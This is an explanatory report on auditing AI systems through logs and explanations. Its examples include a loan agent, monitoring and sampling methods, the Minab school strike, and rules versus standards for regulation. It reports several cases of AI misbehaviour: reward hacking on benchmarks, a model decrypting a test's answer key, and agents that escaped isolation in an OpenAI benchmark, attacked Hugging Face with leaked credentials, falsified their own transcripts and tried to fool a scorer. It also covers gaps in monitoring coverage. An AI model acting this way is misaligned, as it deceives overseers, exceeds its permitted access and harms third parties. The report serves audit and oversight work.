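Tests of faithfulness can disagree about this same case. Suppose the letter names only the debts. A sufficiency test keeps the debts, replaces everything else with ordinary values and still gets a refusal, so the explanation passes. A comprehensiveness test replaces the debts, keeps everything else and also gets a refusal, so the explanation fails. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what it claims. An auditor should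 therefore choose the test that matches the claim. The sufficiency test suits "your debts were enough for a refusal", and the comprehensiveness test suits "without these debts you would have passed".

### What an auditor can require

The bank should choose its explanation method before it sees the results. Otherwise it could try several and send the most convenient reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It includes the exact output explained, the comparison point, the treatment of missing inputs, the random seeds, at least one measure of faithfulness and the known weaknesses. The paper's credit example discloses that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, which makes the method understate their joint effect. If the bank keeps these settings on file, an auditor can recompute the reasons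 for twenty refusals and fail any letter that doesn't match.

An auditor can also check an explanation against a second method, but attribution methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six of them and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Many such comparisons involve methods that measure different things. Before treating a disagreement as real, the auditor should confirm that both methods explain the same output and inputs, use the same comparison and treat missing inputs alike, and that neither result is a rough approximation.

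Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. Two conditional methods would both attribute the decision to the tax band. Researchers have built discriminatory models that look harmless under both SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision. An auditor can reasonably require the bank to investigate disagreements, but shouldn't pass a letter just because two methods agree.

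Explanations can also differ because the models do. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, applied one explanation method to pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear formulas. Each explanation can still be faithful to its own model, since two models can reach the same decision in different ways. But a bank can't faithfully explain its scoring tool by explaining a simpler model that gives the same answers.

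### Claims about a model's internals

In circuit discovery, researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by finding the small set of internal connections that produces it. A provider might want to file such an explanation under Annex IV of the AI Act, which requires a description of the system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation.

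The model was GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019 and has 32,491 connections in this analysis. Its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The study had four steps:

1. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect, and took every option from published work.
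2. Combining the options gave 18,480 planned analyses. One option crashed, which left 15,840, and 7,561 of these found a circuit that met the study's threshold.
3. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model it lay and how widely it was spread.
4. Mahale compared all pairs of analyses and counted how often the statements differed.

The analyses produced different statements in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, supported by 41% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the model's early layers. The second most common, supported by 28%, placed it in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. Even the loosest version of this rule requires 80%, which neither statement reached.

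The headline figure partly reflects the size of the circuits, which varied with the analyst's choices. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs gave different statements, against 38.2% for circuits drawn at random, so discovered circuits carry some information. However, the 27.1% includes circuits of 5,000 connections or more, for which every analysis and every random draw gave the same statement. Among circuits of 2,000 connections or fewer, 34% to 58% of pairs differed, depending on the size.

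Results from one small, old model on one task can't show how often such claims would flip for the loan agent's language model, but the auditor can ask that model's provider to repeat the exercise. Even a unanimous result would leave some doubt, because evidence can be perfectly stable and still track the wrong thing, as Mahale points out.

### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The bank could store this text for every application, and it would probably be the easiest part of the log to read. The model might write that the debts are high for this income and therefore belong on the list of relevant facts. The auditor needs to know whether that reasoning determined the list.

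Researchers can't observe a model's true reasons directly, so they add a cue that could influence its answer and check whether its explanation mentions the cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) describes a test in which models saw easy multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a final question with the square beside a possibly wrong option. If a model switched to the marked option, its reasoning should have mentioned the square. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, mentioned it in 3% of these cases, compared with 17% for the Qwen reasoning model, 25% for DeepSeek's and 35% for Gemini's.

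The rates don't transfer to the loan agent, because those models are old and a square in a quiz is very different from a debt in a credit file. The auditor could still use the method by adding an irrelevant fact to stored applications, rerunning them, and checking whether the reasoning mentions that fact whenever the fact changes the list.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also planted the influence in the reasoning itself, inserting a passage that told the model to leave an expected name, such as Einstein, out of its answer. As the title indicates, the passage affected the answers, but the models didn't report its effect. This is a good reason to store the reasoning when the model produces it rather than ask the model for its reasons after a complaint.

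*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) classifies the reasoning of three models told to stay true to a source. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the instruction without mentioning it. Claude's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had replaced the task with a safety assessment. A reader could see this only by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction, so the log should keep both together. Reassuringly, models that reasoned explicitly about staying true to the source almost always did so.

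Stored reasoning is reliable evidence of what the model wrote, and it helps auditors decide what to replay. An auditor should investigate at once if the reasoning mentions the applicant's nationality, but nationality may have played a part in the decision even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### A running score

Checking letters one by one doesn't show whether explanations are getting worse. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a set of continuous measures, chiefly an "Explainability Debt Score". This is the share of sampled decisions whose explanations score below 0.75 for quality, where

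quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of the prediction that the eight most important inputs account for. Agreement is how closely the rankings from SHAP and LIME match, and stability is how consistent the explanations of similar decisions are from week to week.

None of the formula's three components measures how faithful an explanation is to the model. If a model gives equal weight to 20 inputs and the explanation reports this exactly, the top eight inputs account for only 40% of the total weight. Even with agreement of 0.8 and stability of 0.95, quality is then 0.63 and the explanation fails. The formula would also penalize explanations for changing after an update to the scoring tool, even though they should change.

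The framework has had little validation. Pathak followed one fraud detection system for a year and reports that the score rose by 0.008 a week, a trend that supposedly predicted six months ahead that the score would breach the 0.25 limit in week 50. But the published scores rise from 0.11 in week 1 to 0.23 in week 52, or about 0.002 a week, and never reach 0.25. Starting from the 0.17 recorded in week 26, the score would breach the limit in week 36 at the reported rate and in about week 60 at the actual rate. Pathak, who has a provisional patent application on parts of the framework, acknowledges that the weights still need testing against real audit outcomes in several fields.

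A bank could keep the idea of a running limit but apply it to the share of wrong figures in its refusal letters. To track that share, it could draw 60 refusals each month and rerun the stored scoring tool with the figure from each letter.

### What the letter may claim

| Statement to the applicant | Evidence | May the bank make it? |
|---|---|---|
| With debts of €19,700 or less, you would have reached the minimum score | A rerun of the stored scoring tool | Yes |
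| Your debts were the main reason | An attribution | Only if it names the comparison |
| The language model listed these debts because they were high for your income | The model's written reasoning | No, though it can report that the model wrote this |
| Without the stranger's file, the agent would probably have proposed approval | Replays with and without the file | Only if the replays support it |
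| The clerk refused because of your debts | A signature | No |

The bank's original sentence, "We would have approved the loan", is a slightly stronger claim than the first row because a clerk makes the final decision. The bank can defend it if the log shows that clerks approve nearly everyone who scores 50 or more.

The bank could just as faithfully have written that she would have reached the minimum score with an income of €48,000. That sentence would pass the same rerun, but it wouldn't have helped her find the mistake in her debts.

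## How audit logs are used to assess AI systems

The loan agent may have mixed up credit files for other applicants too. To find out how often, the auditor has to examine thousands of logs, too many to replay or even read in full. Researchers who test AI agents have the same problem. The log of a single run, which they often call a transcript, can fill thousands of pages.

Assessing an AI system from its audit logs takes five steps: choosing what to read, drawing a sample, coding it, checking the coders' work and reaching a conclusion. Coding means labeling each log, for example as "used a stranger's debts" or "did not use a stranger's debts".

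### Choosing what to read

The auditor first defines the behaviour to look for and which logs the findings should cover. The definition has to be specific enough for two readers to agree on what counts, such as "the list of facts includes a debt from a file that isn't the applicant's" rather than "problems with credit files". If the auditor looks only at refusals, the findings will leave out people who got a loan because the system used the file of a stranger with fewer debts.

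Auditors can answer some questions by searching the log instead of reading it. If the log records a file number for every retrieval, a simple search can find every application with two different file numbers. Auditors need to read the log to find behaviour that no field captures, such as a model treating a recent divorce as a sign of risk.

Auditors need a random sample to estimate how common a behaviour is, but a targeted search finds examples faster. OpenAI has used language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. OpenAI says another of its methods, LASER, combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. An auditor could similarly start with applicants who complained, but would also need a random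 sample because the error rate among complaints isn't the rate among all applicants.

Companies that monitor agents continuously often use several layers of review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally human reviewers. Human reviewers see few of the cases that earlier layers don't flag, so somebody also has to check a sample of these. OpenAI lists audits of its current internal traffic among its checks.

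### How many logs to read

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000. The chance that a randomly chosen log doesn't show it is 0.999, and the chance that none of n logs shows it is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The auditor therefore has to read about 3,000 logs. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the rate.

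| Logs read | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 4,600 | 99% |

A single case is weak evidence of how common a behaviour is. One case in 3,000 logs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

The calculation also assumes that the reader never misses a case. If the reader notices only 70% of cases, the auditor needs about 4,300 logs. The auditor needs fewer logs when the population is small. If the bank handled only 3,000 applications all year and three were affected, reading about 1,900 logs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

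Repeated tests are a more serious problem because they aren't independent. A researcher who runs 100 tasks 30 times each has 3,000 logs. But if the behaviour depends entirely on the task, and one task in 1,000 triggers it, the chance that it appears in any of those logs is about 10%, the same as if each task had been run only once.

### Coding the logs and checking the coders

If people do the coding, two of them should label the same logs separately. When the behaviour is rare, their rate of agreement can be high by chance alone. Suppose each coder marks four logs out of 100, and only one log is marked by both. They agree on 94 logs, but two people marking four logs each at random would agree on about 92. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance and is 0 for random agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is 0.22, so the auditor should rewrite the definition of the behaviour before going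 on.

A language model can classify every log, which removes the sampling problem but adds a source of error. Suppose the bank handled 100,000 applications and the agent used a stranger's debts in 100 of them. Suppose also that the model catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Stranger's debts used | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

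Only 8% of the flags are correct, even though the model seems accurate. An auditor can manage this by reading all 1,089 flagged logs and discarding the false alarms. The ten missed cases are harder to find, because the auditor would have to read about 25,600 of the unflagged logs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

Auditors can measure how much the model misses with less work by planting known cases. The auditor copies 50 real logs, adds a stranger's debt to each and mixes the copies in with the other logs. If the model flags 45 of them, its true detection rate for such cases is probably between 78% and 97%. However, planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones, as Xu and Gao showed with a word-counting program.

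If people carefully read a random sample of 3,000 logs and find three cases, the auditor can estimate that there are 100 cases among all 100,000 applications, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 290. The bank still has to find the other applicants, either by using the model or by searching by file number.

### Scores that changed their meaning

Most benchmarks for AI agents report the share of tasks an agent completed. The score doesn't show how the agent completed them, and several teams have found that this matters.

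METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read models' written reasoning to catalogue reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rate was probably higher on RE-Bench because models could see the scoring code there. Without the transcripts, a reader might have mistaken a high RE-Bench score for research ability. METR also concluded that the models knew users didn't want them to cheat, so clearer instructions alone might not have prevented it.

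The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, collected 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks in 2025 and used language models to inspect the logs. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task, so a correct answer from them is not evidence of ability. Others had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. A score that counts only completed bookings treats a charge to the wrong card and a harmless failure as equally bad.

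Reading transcripts can reveal problems that have little effect on a score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported on a run of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require web searches. In nine cases the model found leaked answers, and in two more it identified the test and decrypted the answer key. The behaviour is worrying, but removing all eleven cases would lower the score by less than one percentage point.

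### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest published exercise of this kind concerns agents that broke out of a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

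In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

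The transcripts also showed that an ExploitGym score would have meant little. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so an honest agent could score at most 60% to 70%. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they calculated. But they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and spent days looking for ways to fool it, which led them to Hugging Face.

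#### The records METR received

| Record | Amount | How OpenAI selected it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, forming more than 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the main board's storage area, made on 20 July | Messages that agents sent by other routes |
| First transcripts | About 285 | A search for signs of the intrusion | Most of the activity related to the attack |
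| Later transcripts | 1,196, partly overlapping with the first set | A search for the board's name in runs from 7 to 13 July | Passages lost when an agent's environment restarted, and some endings |
| Times of individual actions | 20, to check the investigators' estimates | Actions the investigators had chosen | All other actions |

The investigators found the gap in the first set of transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the first set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a larger set.

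With that set, the same test located the action behind 93 of 100 messages. The investigators thought they had also identified the agents behind six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 can't support figures that precise. Identifying the agents behind 99 messages is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, and locating 93 actions is compatible with anything from 86% to 97%. Still, few audits of AI systems include a completeness test with a published result, as this one does.

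Because the test started from messages on the board, it couldn't find an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board. The search that selected the transcripts would have missed such an agent too.

Most transcripts had times only for the start and end of a run, so the investigators estimated the rest from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to establish which day a workstream began, but not always which of two agents acted first.

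#### What the investigators established

The investigators could trace the attack from the first leaked password to its end by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day another agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

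The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers, and shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. A search found no agents that tried to warn a person, though between three and six briefly considered it.

The most important finding for anyone who relies on logs is that agents tampered with them. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the recorded command or output of a tool call differs from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. In one, the log has a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". They found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting earlier entries, though many had that goal.

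#### A model as the reader

Three investigators couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search every one for twelve kinds of behaviour and rate what it found. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The model's reports came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators made little or no use of the final results of three searches, including the one for agents evading security checks, because they lacked time.

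Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about how well this worked:

- An early search for deception didn't find the falsified tool calls at all. A later search designed for tampering missed some, including those by the agent that had founded the board.
- In making one early chart, the model left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. In another case it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
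- A different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the board's messages by project. It seemed very unreliable at distinguishing messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.
- GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

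The definition affected the result as much as the reader did. With a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with a looser definition that also covered some other ways of interfering with the scorer gave about 50%. Neither figure is wrong, but reporting only one without its definition would mislead people.

The investigation also had a new kind of conflict of interest, because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They didn't detect any deception, but they weren't confident that they would have. Having a second model from another company code a random sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check. People would still have had to read the cases on which both models agreed, because two models can miss the same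 things.

These errors cast more doubt on the investigators' account of the agents' motives than on their findings about the size of the attack and the order of events. The account of motives depends more on passages that a model selected and summarised, while the other findings rest on messages that they could trace to their authors.

#### What they could not establish

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. OpenAI says that by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on the computers that held it, so they might have deleted or changed entries. The investigators thought tampering was unlikely to have altered the record much, because they saw only failed attempts and little reason for agents to try. But they had no transcripts from those last days and couldn't rule it out.

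Rein (2026) concludes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that when an AI system might be working against its supervisors, they should treat its transcripts and written reasoning as untrusted and protect the recording systems as security-critical. Rein adds that current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. The 7% figure supports both points, since agents did falsify entries but left clear signs of it.

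The investigators also could not test causes by replay, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind about 95% of the agents after the incident. Nobody outside the company could rerun an agent without the message board, or with a solvable task, to see whether it still cheated. The claim that impossible tasks drove agents to the board is plausible and fits the transcripts, but it is an inference from what the agents wrote and did.

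#### Who controlled access

OpenAI decided which records the investigators could see and what they could publish. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own computers. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators couldn't query OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

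OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment. They admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

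This arrangement is less independent than an audit requires, because OpenAI set the boundaries and could end it. Within those boundaries, the evidence is fairly strong. The investigators showed that OpenAI's first selection was badly incomplete, OpenAI confirmed this, and the larger set led to new findings, including the falsified tool calls. OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit but didn't, which suggests it wanted more than a favourable report.

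METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would ideally conduct these investigations or at least review them. The proposal would work better if it also specified in advance who sets the dates and who holds the records.

### Records that nobody used in time

OpenAI had evidence of the problem two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to the company's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using internal software as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time. The company paused some tests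 in early July after an outage and resumed them on 7 July. It didn't detect the suspicious activity that led it to discover the break-in until 19 July.

Somebody had already read the right log entries and drawn the wrong conclusion, so a better log wouldn't have helped here. An auditor should therefore also ask who receives an alert, what they must do about it and whether they have the authority to stop a run.

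In other cases, nobody was reading the logs. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring that began on 21 July. Rein and Kaufman had access to internal code and documentation, and interviewed about a dozen staff. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the review began, the monitor didn't cover training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

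An auditor can learn little from the number of alerts without knowing what share of activity the monitor covers. If a bank's monitor flags two bad refusals in a month, the auditor needs to know whether the monitor checked every application or only those from one branch.

### The strike on Minab

The hardest test of traceability is a deadly military decision with secret records. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children.

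American forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff identify and prioritise targets. Newsweek reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped the forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but published no findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. The administration was still silent at the start of July, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and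 Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings later that month. Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

Most public information about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials. Erfan summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the unreleased review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence. Over-reliance is a finding about the people who used the system, and it doesn't establish that Maven or Claude produced a wrong output.

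The companies have said little more. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

All of these statements could be true together. Maven could have worked exactly as designed on images that were years out of date. A human could have approved the strike after a check too brief to catch the mistake. Claude could have summarised the intelligence on the school, or had nothing to do with it. To choose between these accounts, an investigator would need records of this particular target:

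| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why was the school on the target list? | Every version of the target's entry, with the date and source of each image and the name of the person or program that made each change |
| Did Claude process information about it? | The inputs, outputs and model version for every call linked to that target |
| Did anyone warn that the site was a school? | The warning, its recipients and the time each of them opened it |
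| What did the person who approved the strike check? | Their name and authority, the contents of their screen and the time they spent on the target |
| Did an AI output change the decision? | A replay with and without that output, and the approver's notes from the time |

The first row might settle most of the dispute. If analysts added the site years earlier and nobody updated the entry, the main failure happened before Maven was involved. If Maven proposed or moved up the target that day based on old images, its role was much larger.

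Over-reliance is harder to prove from one case. A rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long staff spent on each target, because many people were working at once and may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. An investigator would need to know that time and, as with the bank's clerks, the share of deliberately wrong proposals that staff had caught in exercises.

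Nobody has said publicly whether these records exist, and the Pentagon's traceability principle arguably doesn't require any of them. An inspector with clearance could examine the records and publish the answers without the images, so secrecy isn't a good reason to leave the questions unanswered. The interviews can fill some gaps, but someone who approved many targets that day may not remember what was on the screen for this target.

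## Ways of turning the terms into tests, compared

If the Pentagon had required a dated history for every entry on a target list, an inspector could check whether it had kept one for the school in Minab. A fixed list of contents like this is one way to turn "traceable" into something an auditor can pass or fail. The bank could write the requirement for its loan records in at least five ways:

- A fixed list of contents: each log entry has a case number, a time, a file number and the version of the component that produced it.
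- Levels set by risk: loans above €20,000 need the fullest records, and smaller loans need less.
- A question the record must answer: an auditor can establish from the record alone whose credit files the agent used.
- A named reader who must succeed at a task: a credit analyst from outside the bank can find a planted wrong file within half an hour.
- The judgment of a qualified assessor: an accredited auditor considers the records adequate.

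| Form | What it measures | Evidence it needs | How repeatable the verdict is | How a company can meet it in form only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Whether each item is present | A sample of entries | High | Fill the fields with useless or false content |
| Levels set by risk | Whether the records match the assessed danger | The risk assessment and the checks for that level | High once somebody has fixed the level, low for the choice of level | Rate the danger as low |
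| Question | Whether the record settles a particular fact | The record, and a second source for the true answer | High for yes-or-no facts | Record only what the question covers |
| Named reader | Whether somebody can use the information | Readers, a task and an answer key | Good with a few hundred attempts, poor with 20 | Pick expert readers or easy tasks |
| Qualified assessor | Whether an expert finds the whole adequate | Whatever the assessor requests | Unknown until two assessors judge the same system separately | Hire a lenient assessor or narrow the scope |

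The same log can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the agent's log has two file numbers for the woman's application, each with a time and a version. The log passes the fixed-list test, but it fails the question test if nothing in the record links the second number to its owner. If the record names the owner on line 900, the log passes the question test but may fail the reader test, because the analyst has only half an hour to read it. An assessor might notice any of these problems or none.

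A log that exposes the bank's mistake should pass all five, because the tests are about the record and not about the loan.

### Two attempts to convert the AI Act into checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn the Act's high-risk rules into checks. It sorts the duties into 11 requirements, divides these into 48 smaller ones and attaches 66 checks, most of them drawn from existing standards, laws and an auditing manual. Each check is either a control, which examines procedures and documents, or a test, which measures how the system behaves.

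Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests. The checks on logs, audit trails and version records are all controls, as is the check on understandable language, in which the assessor confirms that the provider has explained technical terms in plain words. In several of the 13 tests, the assessor only checks whether someone else ran a test, such as whether engineers have tried injecting faults. None of the 13 has a numerical pass mark. In one test, the assessor reviews whether a model's confidence scores are "appropriately aligned" with its performance, and "appropriately" is the same word that made NATO's principle so hard to apply.

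The mapping also cites Article 18, which covers technical documentation, for the duty to keep logs, instead of Article 19. An assessor who followed the citation would look for the wrong retention period.

Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to one real system, which the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. The resulting table has an entry for each relevant check, some describing finished work, such as simulated attacks, and others describing plans. The researchers didn't measure whether two assessors would reach the same verdict, or whether the checks would find a known fault. They present the mapping as a shared reference rather than a set of fixed tests, and it works well as an index of what to look at.

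Some of the 53 controls could become tests without new research. An auditor can alter a copy of a tamper-evident log to see whether verification fails, or test plain-language text on readers, as companies do with medicine leaflets. But another control, that a system's design "aligns with fundamental rights", will probably always require judgment.

The second attempt automates part of the assessor's work. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire and matches them to 20 types of gap, five of which concern logging. The tool uses fixed rules to look for telltale words and a language model to handle ambiguous answers.

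| Logging gap | What the tool looks for in the answers | What an auditor could do with the actual log | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event coverage | Missing categories of mandatory events | Perform known actions and count the entries | Which events are relevant |
| Log structure | Missing fields, or no link between input and output | Inspect a sample of entries | Which fields the log needs |
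| Retention | A stated period shorter than six months | Request an entry from six months ago | Whether the system's purpose calls for longer |
| Automated capture | Manual logging, or logging of samples only | Run test applications | Very little |
| Traceability for audits | Logs without a link to the system's version | Ask for the version behind twenty refusals | How closely a rerun must match |

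The tool's mandatory fields include an operator's identity and risk flags. These are sensible choices, but they come from the developers, not the Act.

Driouich and colleagues tested the tool on 41 questionnaire items from nine systems, in which two experts had marked 37 gaps. The published precision and recall imply that the tool correctly identified 32 of the gaps and raised 8 false alarms. GPT-4o, given a few examples, identified 24 gaps and raised 29 false alarms. The tool's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.831, compared with 0.533 for GPT-4o.

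The tool scored a perfect 1.00 on retention, as expected for a check that only compares two numbers. The published table of true gaps includes only two kinds of logging gap, retention and log structure, each in one system, so the evaluation provides little evidence of how well the tool finds the other three kinds. The researchers also didn't formally compute how often their two experts agreed, and they want qualified people to review every result.

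A more basic limitation is that the tool doesn't inspect any logs. A bank that answers "we keep all logs for twelve months" passes the retention check even if a program deletes them every week. An auditor can get better evidence within minutes by asking for one entry from last spring.

### The case for leaving the terms open

Both attempts leave a good deal to judgment, and there is a serious argument that laws should do the same:

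1. AI systems differ so much that no exact requirement suits them all.
2. Nobody knows which records will matter until a system is in use.
3. A company with an exact rule to follow does what the rule requires and no more.
4. An exact rule would therefore be wrong for many systems, soon out of date and easy to satisfy without achieving its purpose.
5. A competent assessor who applies a broad term to each system avoids these problems.

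Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. In this debate, a "standard" is a broad legal term such as "reasonable care", not a document from ISO. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards.

Any exact rule will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss others it should. This is an argument against one rule for all AI, but it has much less force against a rule for credit scoring alone. The Act already lists what logs must contain for one specific use, remote biometric identification.

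Kaplow's analysis also suggests that a rule is worth writing when it will be applied often, because a rule costs more to write, while a standard costs more each time somebody has to work out what it means. To use invented figures, suppose a detailed list for credit scoring costs €2 million to write and each audit against it costs €5,000. An open term costs €200,000 to write, but each audit costs €20,000 because the assessor and the bank argue over what is enough. The list becomes cheaper after 120 audits. Europe has thousands of banks, so a list for lenders would soon pay for itself. The open term may well be cheaper for a military system that exists in only one copy.

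ISO/IEC's draft logging standard supports the second premise. According to its introduction, the relevance of an event can change with users' needs, operating conditions and interactions with other AI systems. For records, though, this is a poor reason to wait. A court can decide years later whether a bank treated a customer fairly, but it can't recover a file number that the agent never logged. This uncertainty is a better reason to record the basics from the first day and revise the list every year or two. An exact requirement can also vary with circumstances, as in the draft's example of logging more often during a cyberattack.

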